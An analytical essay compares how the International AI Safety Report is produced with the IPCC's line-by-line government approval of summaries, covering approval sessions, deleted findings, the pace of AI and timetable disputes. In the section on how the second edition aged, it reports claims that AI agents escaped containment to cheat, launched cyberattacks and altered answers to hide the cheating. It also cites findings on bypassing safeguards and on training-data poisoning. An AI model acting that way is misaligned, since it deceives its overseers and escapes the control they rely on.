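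Under the Report's rules, the large country would have to rely on its nominee, who could raise the sentence at a panel meeting and comment on the draft. If the nominee showed that the writers had overlooked a large study, the writers would probably change the sentence, as they would for any other reviewer. If the nominee objected only that the sentence might alarm voters, the Chair could leave it as it was. The nominee could then ask for a note of disagreement, and the Report would come out on time with the sentence in it. The country also couldn't offer to accept the sentence in return for a change elsewhere, because publication doesn't require its acceptance.

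The country's government might not even get the note. If its nominee was a professor who thought the sentence was right, the government could try to nominate someone else, but it has no separate right to comment. It could also stay out of the panel, which would weaken the Report's standing somewhat, but the writers can publish without any particular country, as they did in 2026 when the United States had no nominee.

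The country with the unemployed clerks would also lose a power it has at the IPCC, where its delegate could refuse to let the others delete the sentence. In the Report, if the Chair decided to cut it, that country's nominee could only argue and ask for a note. When the Report's founders gave up government approval, they removed a way for states to weaken findings, which is the use people usually discuss, but also a way for a state to protect a finding that another state dislikes.

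The example assumes that the Chair wants to keep a well-supported sentence that a powerful country opposes. The rules give him the right to refuse a change, but they can't ensure that he uses it, and a timid Chair might soften the sentence after one phone call from a minister. Outsiders might never know, because the advisory panel's comments are not public.

### How many governments take part?

Different documents give the number of countries behind the Report as 28, 29, 30 or "over 30". Most of the differences come from how people count the international organisations.

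| Date | Document | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley mandate | 29 | EU | 30 |
| May 2024 | Interim report | 30 | EU, UN | 32 |
| January 2025 | First full edition | 30 | EU, UN, OECD | 33 |
| October and November 2025 | Key Updates | 30 | EU, UN, OECD | 33 |
| February 2026 | Second full edition | 29 | EU, UN, OECD | 32 |

The figure of 28 is from Pouget and colleagues, who write that the UK led 28 countries and the EU in launching the Report. Adding the UK gives the 29 in the mandate. The UK government later wrote that 30 nations had agreed to the Report at Bletchley. The extra country may have joined after the summit, but there seems to be no published explanation. The 2024 rules refer to one representative from the UN and 31 from nations, which is correct only if the EU counts as a nation.

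In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues write of nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". This correctly counts the two groups together but could be misread as more than 30 countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a notice on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), lists 29 nations and three organisations. There can also be fewer people than seats. In July 2025, for example, Australia and the Philippines had not yet filled theirs.

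In 2026, 29 countries have a nominee, compared with the IPCC's 195 member states. The 29 include China, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, and more than half of the world's people live in them, but most governments have no nominee.

The IPCC's figure counts the governments that may take part, and some do much less than others. According to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*, the United States kept its delegation away from a meeting in February 2025, stopped funding the organisation and nominated no authors for its reports. In January 2026 it announced that it was withdrawing, and the IPCC answered that participation remained open to every member country. An American delegation could therefore return to a later session and negotiate the next summary. A government outside the Report's advisory panel has no such right, because the seats went to countries invited to Bletchley.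 The rules call for a membership review after each AI summit, but by February 2026 the panel had added no new country, only the OECD.

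## What does line-by-line approval do to a summary, and what does it gain?

Line-by-line approval usually makes an IPCC summary longer and better explained, but it has also removed findings that mattered to climate negotiations. Governments then find it hard to dispute the approved text. The founders of the International AI Safety Report avoided both effects by leaving out the plenary, so judging their choice requires estimating how large each effect is.

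### How an approval session works

By the time delegates meet, their governments have commented on the summary in writing, and a drafting team, usually two authors from each chapter, has had about two weeks to respond. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes when to release the final draft as a tactical choice for the co-chairs. Delegates who get it early have time to prepare detailed objections, but if it arrives too late, they open the session by complaining about the delay. They often receive it only a day or even an hour before the session.

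The session takes about five days. Staff project the summary on a screen, and the authors responsible for each passage join the co-chair on the podium to explain what they have changed since the last draft and which findings in the full volume support the text. Delegates then ask questions and object. The co-chair presses them for specific wording, and the authors judge whether each proposal fits their chapter. Delegates can spend hours on three or four introductory sentences, because they don't need technical knowledge to have an opinion about them.

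If a disagreement drags on, the chair moves it out of the main room into either a huddle, which is an informal talk at the back of the hall or in a corridor, or a contact group. A contact group is a scheduled meeting that can last for days, run by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. Delegates there can question the authors at length, and some send photographs of the proposed wording to their governments. Any agreed text then goes back to the full session, where other delegates can still object. The matter closes when nobody else asks to speak (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022, *Governmental Approval*).

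If delegates cannot agree on a passage, they can delete it or record the disagreement in a footnote. Governments rarely want to be named in the summary, so the threat of a footnote can also press a holdout to give way. At a session in Madrid in 1995, Mohammad Al Sabban, who led the Saudi delegation, objected to text from a contact group that no Saudi delegate had attended. When the lead author, Ben Santer, lost his temper, Al Sabban told him that his job was to serve governments, "not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia withdrew the objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote, as Hughes recounts.

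The IPCC procedures give authors only a say, but in practice authors can usually refuse a change. De Pryck and Hulme explain that the organisation would face severe criticism if delegates altered a statement without the authors' consent, although authors are also under strong pressure to compromise. During the approval of the 2014 Synthesis Report, delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. According to John Broome, a philosopher and one of the authors, the authors threatened to resign, and the delegates reached agreement the next day. Threatening to resign would be out of proportion to a smaller change, such as the loss of one adverb.

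Every member government may object, but few do so often. Hughes counted the recorded interventions at the three working groups' sessions of 2021 and 2022. The EU and its member countries made 24% of them, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. Of the 177 countries that have attended at least one approval of a Synthesis Report, 104 typically sent a single delegate, who cannot sit in two contact groups at once. So when a summary is approved, no government present has blocked it, but perhaps only thirty have helped to shape it.

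### What changes between the draft and the approved text

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the approved texts of the eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments with the drafts that governments received for written comment. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%.

For the 2014 summary on impacts and adaptation, they also classified each of the 886 changes by purpose. The summary's authors had made 598 of these before the session, in response to written comments, and the other 288 came during the session. The earlier changes more often served clarity (20% of the purposes, against 13% in the session) and scientific rigour (18% against 10%). In the session, delegates and authors more often made changes to improve policy relevance (15% against 6%) or to include a wide enough range of examples (15%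 against 8%).

About two thirds of the changes, including most of those that made the text clearer, therefore came from written review, which does not need a plenary. This matters for the International AI Safety Report, whose advisory panel also comments on drafts. But authors may take written comments more seriously when they know they will soon meet the same governments in person. Mach and colleagues suggest that authors dealt with some concerns more thoroughly face to face, when they needed the governments' agreement.

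One of the study's four authors, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group whose summary they classified, and he called the approval process "a little jewel", according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. Inside knowledge helped the team tell why a sentence had changed, but they were also judging a process that one of them had run. Labels such as "policy relevance" also don't show whether a sentence became stronger or weaker.

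Most of the politically sensitive passages that Mach and colleagues examined grew longer during approval. In the 2013 summary on physical science, added explanation lengthened the text on cumulative emissions from 145 to 275 words. The findings in that text are the basis of the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. According to *Changing climate change* (Lahn, 2021), China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, which was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The chapter's authors had heard rumours of resistance and prepared their chapter for it sentence by sentence.

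Other passages shrank or disappeared. In the 2014 mitigation summary, a section on international cooperation fell from 677 words to 233. The Synthesis Report of the same year lost a box on the objective of the UN climate convention. Yet a similar box in the summary on impacts had grown by a third when delegates approved it months earlier. The subject alone can't explain this difference. Mach and colleagues think the mood of a session and the skill of its chair also matter.

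Word counts show little about what happened to a particular finding, so the examples below show changes to individual sentences. They come from two reports by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that sends observers to the sessions. *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) covers the mitigation summary, and *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) covers the latest Synthesis Report. The last column is a matter of judgement, and the delegates who proposed the changes would often describe them more favourably.

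| Year | Draft | Approved text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The report "focuses on" the literature | It "assesses" the literature | Clearer |
| 2014 | Emissions rose faster in 2000–2010 than in each of the three decades before | Emissions kept rising from 1970 to 2010, with larger absolute increases towards the end | Weaker |
| 2014 | More than half of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750 came in the last 40 years, with the tonnages | About half did, without the tonnages | Slightly weaker |
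| 2014 | Emissions by countries' income group | None | Deleted |
| 2023 | Carbon dioxide and methane named in brackets as the main gases behind warming | No brackets; a footnote gives each gas's contribution | More exact, less prominent |
| 2023 | Emissions from 1990 to 2019 as a share of the historical total | Shares for 1850–1989 (58%) and 1990–2019 (42%) | Fuller |

Some attempts to weaken a sentence fail. The 2014 draft attributed 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010 to burning fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia wanted to remove the words "fossil fuels" and start the period in 1970, which it said would lower the share. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's Chair, warned of headlines about a few countries removing a finding. Delegates agreed to the longer period, but the share was about the same, and the approved sentence gives 78% for fossil fuels and industrial processes together. Saudi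 Arabia gained almost nothing from the change of dates because the authors still controlled the numbers.

Governments can also keep a sentence out by blocking another government's proposal. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* collects examples from 2023. Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia resisted. India, Bolivia and China wanted it to mention technology transfer to poorer countries, but the United States resisted. Neither proposal succeeded. Blocking a proposal differs from deleting text the scientists had written, although critics of approval often count the two together.

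*Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (De Pryck, 2021) helps to explain why summaries grow. De Pryck used ethnographic methods to study the 2014 Synthesis Report, and argues that authors and governments reach consensus on the document as a whole, not on each statement. Each side finds its own views somewhere in the text, so it accepts some sentences it would not have chosen. This makes it easier to add a sentence for one country than to remove another country's. She also finds that the resulting language tends to present climate change as a problem without politics or local context, a drawback that word counts don't show.

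While others think the summaries come out too weak, Pielke, a critic of the IPCC, argues that its process exaggerates. As evidence, *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* cites a study by Galiani and colleagues, which used three language models to score texts and found that the summaries state their conclusions more strongly than the technical summaries behind them. But the authors draft the summaries, and choosing the main findings from a long volume may by itself make a text sound stronger. To find out whether delegates strengthen or weaken a summary, one would have to compare the draft they received with the text they approved.

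### The figures that disappeared in Berlin

The best-documented deletion took place in April 2014, when delegates met in Berlin to approve the mitigation summary. The draft presented countries' emissions by the World Bank's four income groups, from low to high. The authors defended this choice on scientific grounds, saying that income was the most important determinant of a country's emissions of all the indicators they had assessed, and that four groups gave the clearest contrast.

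Several developing countries objected. Howard (2014), in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, names Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, citing David Victor, an IPCC author. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the objectors argued that a country's income at one point in time does not capture history, and that the income groups would end up in the talks on a new climate treaty. They had a point, because income groups draw attention to the rapid recent growth of emissions in emerging economies, while a division by historical emissions draws attention to the countries that industrialised first. Both are accurate, but each suits a different side in a negotiation.

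A contact group spent three days on the problem. On the last day, the authors offered to remove the word "income" from the section, except in a footnote on methods, and to use four largely unchanged groups. Some countries still refused, and the co-chairs proposed deleting the figures. Mach and colleagues count three figures and ten panels lost.

Governments also cut much of the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped write it, complained that they had removed almost 75% of the text in a two-hour contact group, leaving "a summary by policy-makers, not a summary for them". Mach and colleagues counted the words in comparable paragraphs and found a 66% reduction, which is close to his estimate.

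In July 2014, three groups of authors from the same assessment debated the affair in the journal *Science*. Victor and two colleagues published the missing data and argued that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of review. Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the session, disagreed about how much harm this had done. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock, 2014) reports his view that the authors' involvement had kept the approved text scientifically credible and consistent with the full report. He and Victor were partly answering different questions, since a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit something important.

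Navroz Dubash and two colleagues defended approval. SEI's *political implications of data presentation* summarises their view that it gives governments a degree of ownership that distinguishes the IPCC from any number of technical reports. They wanted scientists and officials to discuss the political implications of data earlier. Victor thought this too optimistic and told Howard that almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had hinted at the fight to come. But Hughes quotes governments' written comments on the final draft that already dispute how the authors had grouped countries, and she traces the quarrel back to the approval of the outline. The authors therefore had some warning, though earlier talks might not have produced a deal.

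The full volume kept the deleted material, so researchers could still find it, and the row probably led more scientists to read the figures. But a minister who read only the summary would not have known the figures existed.

### Does approval commit a government to the findings?

In 2009, Pachauri told a UN summit that governments had approved the latest IPCC assessment and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". That ownership is the main argument for approval. A negotiator can hardly dismiss a sentence as the opinion of some scientists if a colleague from the same ministry agreed to it in plenary. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025), in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, write that the approved view usually goes unquestioned in UN climate talks, which also work by consensus.

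The United States approved the summary of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming with a reservation. At the UN climate conference that December, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report. According to De Pryck and Hulme, the four countries were concerned that others could use it to call for more stringent action. Approval seems to make it harder for a government to deny a finding, but the government can still reject what others think should be done about it.

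Approved summaries can also help people outside government. De Pryck and Hulme note that civil society groups have used them as evidence in climate lawsuits, relying on the summaries' political status. A court might give weight to an unapproved report too, but the claimant could not argue that the defendant government had agreed to its wording.

Delegates and scientists also learn from each other during approval. In a contact group, officials who will later negotiate on climate policy can ask the scientists what a term means and why they chose it. The scientists learn which of their phrases officials don't understand. Field told Inside Climate News that approval was the only place where scientists could "road test" their explanations. Charles Kolstad, an economist who worked on the 2014 mitigation report, was unhappy that it looked censored but pleased by how much the diplomats cared about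 its contents.

This learning may not spread far beyond the delegates. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (2025) notes that little is known about how well members of parliament understand the summaries' main messages. It found that British members underestimated how soon emissions have to peak. British officials have been among the IPCC's most active delegates for decades, so having well-informed delegates evidently does not ensure that a country's parliament understands the findings.

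The evidence for ownership is also weaker than the evidence about changes to the text. It comes largely from people who ran or observed the sessions, and we can't test how a climate conference would have gone with an unapproved summary. Text that governments have not approved line by line can also reach negotiators. Governments only had to accept the full 2007 mitigation volume as a whole. One of its tables, later known as the Bali Box, set out how developed and developing countries might share the work of cutting emissions. Hughes cites a study that traced the table's influence on that year's talks in Bali, where it shaped the discussion, although the parties eventually rejected the approach.

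### When governments cannot agree on a summary

A body that needs consensus may end up with nothing to publish, and the IPCC has come close. In 1990, governments rejected its first attempt at an overall synthesis, and delegates assembled a replacement largely from extracts of existing summaries, finishing a day late. In 1995, a dispute over putting a lower monetary value on lives in poorer countries forced the mitigation working group to hold an extra session.

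More recently, the time needed to reach agreement has kept some smaller delegations from staying to the end. The March 2023 session in Interlaken ran two full days over schedule, and many delegates from developing countries had to leave because they could not change their travel plans. "The inclusive process is not happening," one said on the Saturday, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. EcoWatch reports that by Sunday nobody from Africa remained, and the departing Brazilian delegate said South America would have nobody either. Out of fairness to those who had gone, the remaining delegates informally agreed not to change the text unless they had to.

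In 2025, governments could not agree on a summary for the seventh edition of the UN Environment Programme's Global Environment Outlook. They had negotiated one line by line for every earlier edition since the first in 1997, and Taipei Times (2025) reports that they had never before failed to agree. The full report, the work of 287 scientists from 82 countries, was published without the summary. Inger Andersen, the programme's director, called the failure "regrettable" but said that the integrity of the full report was beyond question.

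The United States appears to have played a large part in blocking the summary. *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*, a news story on the Greek website e-mc2.gr, quotes someone involved in the report who said the American delegation did not attend the meeting. It joined by teleconference at the very end and said it could not agree with most of the report, including on climate change, biodiversity, fossil fuels, plastics and subsidies. SDG News adds Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran to the countries that blocked the summary. *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*, an AFP report carried by eNCA, describes the dispute as part of a wider trend of countries, oil producers in particular, using consensus rules to frustrate action on fossil fuels and plastic.

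The programme published its own summary instead, as UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook 7 Executive Summary* (2025). At the UN Environment Assembly that December, ministers welcomed the report's launch in their declaration. But delegates could not agree on how to reflect the report in their decisions, and they left it out of the decision on the programme's medium-term strategy, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). The lack of an approved summary may not explain this, because governments that disliked the findings enough to block a summary would probably have resisted a reference to them anyway.

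The Outlook thus became an expert text that no government had approved, much like the International AI Safety Report. But governments had tried to agree on the Outlook's findings and failed, which gives opponents something to cite. Bengio and his team never asked governments to approve their text, so no government has had occasion to reject it. A body considering line-by-line approval should therefore weigh its benefits against the damage a failed session would do.

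### What has the Report achieved without approval?

The Report's clearest achievement is that it has appeared regularly with its contested findings intact. If the advisory panel had needed consensus in 2026, and the American government had taken part and acted as it did over the Outlook, there might have been no summary. The writers could also keep their plain sentence about AI companies and biological weapons, which a government protecting those companies could have delayed in a plenary.

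It is harder to say what governments have done with these findings. Their help with staff, advisers and publicity shows that they support producing the Report, but not that they have used it to make decisions.

A citation in a law, an industry code, a national strategy or a summit declaration is better evidence, because it shows that somebody who drafts policy found the Report useful or at least respectable. It is still weak evidence of influence, because officials often settle a policy first and look for references afterwards. They might also have learned the same thing from the studies the Report reviews. A declaration that welcomes a report also doesn't commit anyone to its contents, as ministers demonstrated with the Outlook.

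A changed decision would be stronger evidence. For instance, a regulator might lower the threshold at which a company has to test a model and cite a finding in the Report as the reason. An earlier draft showing the old threshold would strengthen the evidence further. Public evidence of this kind seems scarce, but that proves little because the Report is still new. Even after more than three decades, researchers have also struggled to isolate the IPCC's influence on climate policy, because so many other things affect what governments do.

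The Report does not commit governments to its findings as line-by-line approval would. If a country's negotiator denied next year that AI models can assist with cyberattacks, others could reply only that the country's nominee had seen the draft and that no disagreement from the nominee was published, not that the country had agreed to a sentence saying so.

This lack may matter less for AI than it would for climate change. The IPCC's summaries feed into treaty negotiations, in which almost every government in the world meets each year and has to agree on a text. Ownership is valuable there because it leaves governments fewer facts to dispute. The same negotiations give governments a reason to fight over the summaries, as the Berlin delegates did. The Report doesn't feed into any such negotiations. Until countries begin to negotiate binding rules on AI, government approval might therefore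 benefit the Report less than it benefits the IPCC, and provoke fewer fights.

The records of the two bodies can't show which procedure is better. The IPCC is 35 years older, involves far more governments and covers a different subject, and any of these could explain a difference in influence. The closest thing to a fair test is within the IPCC, where the same scientists write the chapters and the summaries, but governments negotiate only the summaries line by line. Ministers and journalists mostly read the summaries, but these are a few dozen pages long while the chapters run to thousands, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in readership is due to approval.

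## Does the speed of AI explain the departures?

The Report's team explains part of its procedure by the speed of AI. In the first Key Update, which the UK government published in October 2025, Bengio wrote that the field was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and that significant changes could come within months or even weeks. If a year is too long, the IPCC's cycle of five to seven years is far too long, but this does not necessarily mean that the founders had to drop the plenary for the same reason.

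Bengio gave the speed of AI as the reason for publishing short updates between editions. Neither he nor the UK government seems to have argued that governments had no time to approve a text. The wider explanation, that speed accounts for the departures from IPCC procedures, is an inference from his narrower claim. One way to test it is to add up how long the IPCC's steps take and see which of them would fit into a year.

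### The two Key Updates

The first Key Update came out on 15 October 2025 and has about 20 pages before its references. The second full edition has 220 pages, according to Transformer. Clare and Prunkl led the update's writing group of 16. Besides the advisory panel, the list of contributors includes 23 senior advisers, and the team thanked five other researchers for comments and support. *First key update* (2025), a web page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also lists four Australian organisations as contributors, so some civil society groups and companies took part too.

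The writers covered what AI models could do and five areas of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI companions, the labour market, and people's ability to monitor and control AI systems. Their main revision concerned how developers improve models. Developers had mostly built larger models and used more data, but by late 2025 many of the biggest gains came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly, and from giving models more computing power while they work on an answer. The best models could answer about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts in over 100 fields, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024.

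The passage on jobs changed much less. Many more people were using AI at work, and one study found that employment might be declining among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. But the overall figures for jobs and wages had barely changed.

The second Key Update followed six weeks later, on 25 November. It has about 17 pages before its references and revises what the first full edition said about managing risks. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), a press release from the Chair's office, gives its main technical findings. Skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time, and as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could compromise a model. Open models were less than a year behind the leading ones.

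The update also covered rules and company policies. At least 12 companies had published or announced a policy on how they would test and control their most capable models, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. The EU had issued a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and China had revised its AI safety framework. The version published by the UK government says it was too early to tell whether these measures worked. That is a reasonable limit for a short update, which can tell a minister that a policy exists long before anyone can know whether it has had any effect.

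The second full edition appeared ten weeks after the second Key Update, so the team brought out three publications in about 16 weeks. It seems to have published none since. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted only two Key Updates when it revised its page on 1 June 2026, and no later one appears to have come out by early December. The speed of AI doesn't easily explain this gap. The team introduced Key Updates because a year was too long to wait, yet ten months have passed since the February edition. The writers may be busy with a third edition, or Bengio with the UN Panel, but either way the Report's timing depends on something other than the pace of AI.

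### How quickly the second edition aged

Even the first Key Update was out of date in one respect on the day it appeared. It reported that the best models could solve over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software engineering tasks. In a press release the same day, the Chair's office said the figure had passed 70% since the team finished the text (*First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, PR Newswire, 2025).

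The second edition has been out longer. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues illustrated progress in mathematics with gold-medal results on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils that uses problems with known solutions. In November 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily digest of AI news, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, by working with the company's model Claude.

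The evidence on control has changed too. The first Key Update noted that the evidence of models misleading their evaluators came mainly from laboratories. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026, the Chair said that in recent months AI agents from leading companies had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide the cheating. This doesn't necessarily refute the second edition's statement that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control, because an agent that breaks out for a while has not escaped human control for good. But someone who relied in October on that edition, published in February, would have missed the most relevant evidence.

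The passages on governance also went out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most risk management measures were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some of them law. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that by July the US government had directed Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models because of their cyber capabilities, and that OpenAI had at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request.

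The team is right that AI is moving fast, at least in what models can do and how governments and companies respond. It is less clearly right about the effects on society. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves rapidly but evidence about its risks is slow to emerge. Their article on the first Key Update makes a similar point about the economy, that people need time to fit AI into their work and researchers need time to collect data on the results. A reported test score may be out of date within weeks, but a cautious sentence about employment could probably wait through several months of review without much harm. Speed therefore justifies the departures better for some chapters than for others.

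### How long the IPCC's steps take

The IPCC's procedures set minimum periods for the formal steps between a first draft and an approved summary. For a working group's volume, these are:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Experts review the first draft | Normally 8 weeks, at least 6 |
| Governments and experts review the second draft | At least 8 weeks |
| Governments comment on the final draft of the summary | At least 8 weeks |
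| Delegates approve the summary in session | 5 to 7 working days |
| Total | About 23 to 25 weeks |

The IPCC sets this session length for the Synthesis Report, but a working group's session takes about as long. The Synthesis Report has only one round of review. Its drafts then go to governments eight weeks before the session, so its formal steps take about 17 weeks. None of these figures includes the time authors need to write a draft or revise it between rounds, but the plenary can shorten any of the review periods.

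The team had just under 29 weeks between the mandate of 2 November 2023 and the Seoul summit on 22 May 2024. Following the IPCC's review periods would have left four to six weeks to find writers, agree on rules with the advisory panel, write a first draft and revise it twice, which no team could have done well. Lack of time is therefore enough to explain the interim report's lighter review, although governments had set the deadline themselves by tying the report to a summit.

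The explanation is much weaker for the second edition, which came out 53 weeks after the first. The IPCC's steps would have taken 25 of those weeks, leaving 28 for planning, writing and revising. That would have been tight, since the planning phase alone lasted from February to July 2025. But a team that knew a plenary was coming could have planned faster, or governments could have agreed to shorter reviews. A yearly report with government approval would be hard work, but not impossible in the time available.

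A stronger objection is that the IPCC's steps would make the evidence older by the time anyone could read it. For reviewers to see all the evidence in the report, the team would have to stop adding studies when the second review began, at least 17 weeks before the end of the session. For the first full edition, the writers stopped about eight weeks before publication, so the evidence would have been at least two months older. This is a real drawback in a field where eight weeks was already long enough for OpenAI to announce o3. But it mostly affects the passages about capabilities, and Bengio dealt with o3 by adding a note at the front. He could have done the same with an approved summary, as long as the note was plainly his own.

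### Where the rest of the IPCC's cycle goes

About 25 weeks is a small part of an IPCC cycle. According to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, the delegation of Antigua and Barbuda pointed out that the proposed length of the seventh assessment (AR7), about six and a half years, matched the last two cycles. The formal steps for the three volumes and the Synthesis Report would fill only just over a quarter of those roughly 340 weeks even if the IPCC handled each report in turn, and in practice the volumes overlap.

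Much of the time needed for an IPCC report passes before anyone starts writing. The IPCC chose authors for its seventh cycle in August 2025, about two years after the cycle began. In that time, governments have to decide which reports they want, experts draft outlines, delegates agree on them, and governments nominate authors. The first volume then takes close to three years to write and review.

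Governments also ask the IPCC for many reports. Besides the three volumes and a Synthesis Report due in 2029, the seventh cycle includes a special report on cities, two reports on methods for counting emissions and removals of carbon dioxide, and a revision of the guidelines on adaptation. Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, an account of the meeting that settled this list, quotes a scientist who was "not thrilled" about another full set of working group reports because they would "not say that much new". This is only one scientist's view, but it is hard to imagine anyone saying the same about AI. She thought that full reports every six or seven years might be too frequent, while the Report's team thinks that one a year is too few.

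The speed of AI largely explains why the report doesn't follow a multi-year cycle. If a team took two years to agree on an outline for a report on AI, some of the planned chapters would cover topics that no longer mattered. When the first full edition came out in January 2025, reasoning models were so new that their implications were unclear, but by October millions of people were using them daily.

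The Report is also much smaller, a single volume written by a small team. It could have come out faster than an IPCC volume even if AI had been changing slowly, so the speed of AI does not explain all of the difference in timing.

### Faster routes in climate science

The IPCC and climate scientists outside it have also needed to publish faster than a full assessment cycle allows. Their faster publications show which steps people drop first when short of time.

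The IPCC's own short form is the Technical Paper. The plenary can decide to produce one, or the conference of the UN climate convention can request one if the Bureau agrees. Lead authors write a draft, which experts and governments review at the same time for at least four weeks. At least two review editors help the authors revise it, and governments then have at least four more weeks for a final review. The two rounds of review take at least eight weeks in total, with no plenary session afterwards to approve the paper. The first page must carry a statement that experts and governments reviewed the paper but that the plenary did not consider it for acceptance or approval.

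The IPCC itself gives up line-by-line approval when it wants a short, quick publication, which makes the Report's practice look less unusual. But it limits these Technical Papers to material from its existing reports, whereas a Key Update covers what has happened since the last edition. The first Key Update could not have been a Technical Paper under the IPCC's rules, because its main subject was the progress of reasoning models since January 2025, which no earlier report could have covered. The IPCC can also publish workshop proceedings, which may contain new research, but these do not go through its formal review.

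A special report can assess new research and still get government approval. The best-known example is the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. Governments asked for it at the Paris climate conference in December 2015, the IPCC agreed in April 2016, and delegates approved the summary in October 2018. The process took two and a half years from the IPCC's decision to the approved text, even though governments considered the subject urgent. The IPCC kept all its usual steps, from the scoping meeting to the approval session, and saved time mainly by covering one question instead of the whole subject. The Report's team later did something similar when it limited the Key Updates to a few topics.

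Climate scientists publish yearly figures outside the IPCC. Since 2023, a large group led by Piers Forster of the University of Leeds has published *Indicators of Global Climate Change* each year in a scientific journal. The group updates the figures policymakers use most, such as greenhouse gas emissions, human-caused warming and the remaining carbon budget, using methods close to those of the latest IPCC assessment. Each update goes through peer review but not government approval.

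In climate science, governments approve the main findings every several years, and scientists update the numbers in between without their approval. The Report has a similar pair of publications, the full edition and the Key Update, but governments approve neither. If speed were the only reason to depart from the IPCC, the founders would probably have dropped approval for the updates and kept it, in some form, for the main summary.

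### The dispute over the seventh assessment

A plenary can slow an assessment down through scheduling as well as through formal review periods. Governments have to agree on when the reports will appear, and for the seventh assessment they have now failed to do so at six sessions in a row.

The dispute is about the second global stocktake, a review of countries' progress towards the goals of the Paris Agreement that ends in 2028. Some governments want all three volumes finished that year for use in the review. Others want to spread them over 2028 and 2029. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, sets out the case for more time. The IPCC chose the authors so late that a 2028 deadline would leave them less than three years, and fitting the reports to the stocktake would, on this view, politicise the science.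 Antigua and Barbuda's reply about the length of past cycles does not quite answer this, because the late start has left authors less time to write even though the cycle as a whole would be of normal length.

At a session in Peru in October 2025, the IPCC proposed approving the volumes in May, June and July 2028, but governments did not agree. When they met in Bangkok in March 2026, they had the IPCC's *Progress with the Timeline of the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2026), an overview they had requested of their earlier talks. Positions still did not change, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and the friction spread to other items, including the IPCC's principles and procedures. Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock* reports that Skea said afterwards that the meeting had produced "minimal outcomes" and that most of its formal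 decisions were to postpone deciding.

Delegates tried again in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026. A contact group came up with seven possible timetables and cut them to four:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
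| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The options' delivery dates differ little for the first volume and by up to ten months for the last. Under every option, only the volume on physical science would be ready by June 2028, when the technical phase of the stocktake ends. Two options would still deliver all three volumes by the end of 2028. The difference the governments are arguing over is real, but smaller than six failed sessions would suggest.

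Skea suspended the session, and delegates met again online in the first days of December. They agreed on a budget for 2027, so the authors can continue their work, but again put off the decision on dates, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). As of 4 December 2026, the volumes have no agreed publication dates.

For the Report, this record is a better argument against a plenary than the 25 weeks of review periods, because a team can plan around a fixed delay but not around governments that may take three years to agree on a date. If the advisory panel had needed consensus on when to publish, a country that wanted less attention for the findings could have asked to delay publication until a later summit, and then until the one after that. The Report's rules avoid this by fixing the timing of the first two publications in advance and giving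 the panel no vote.

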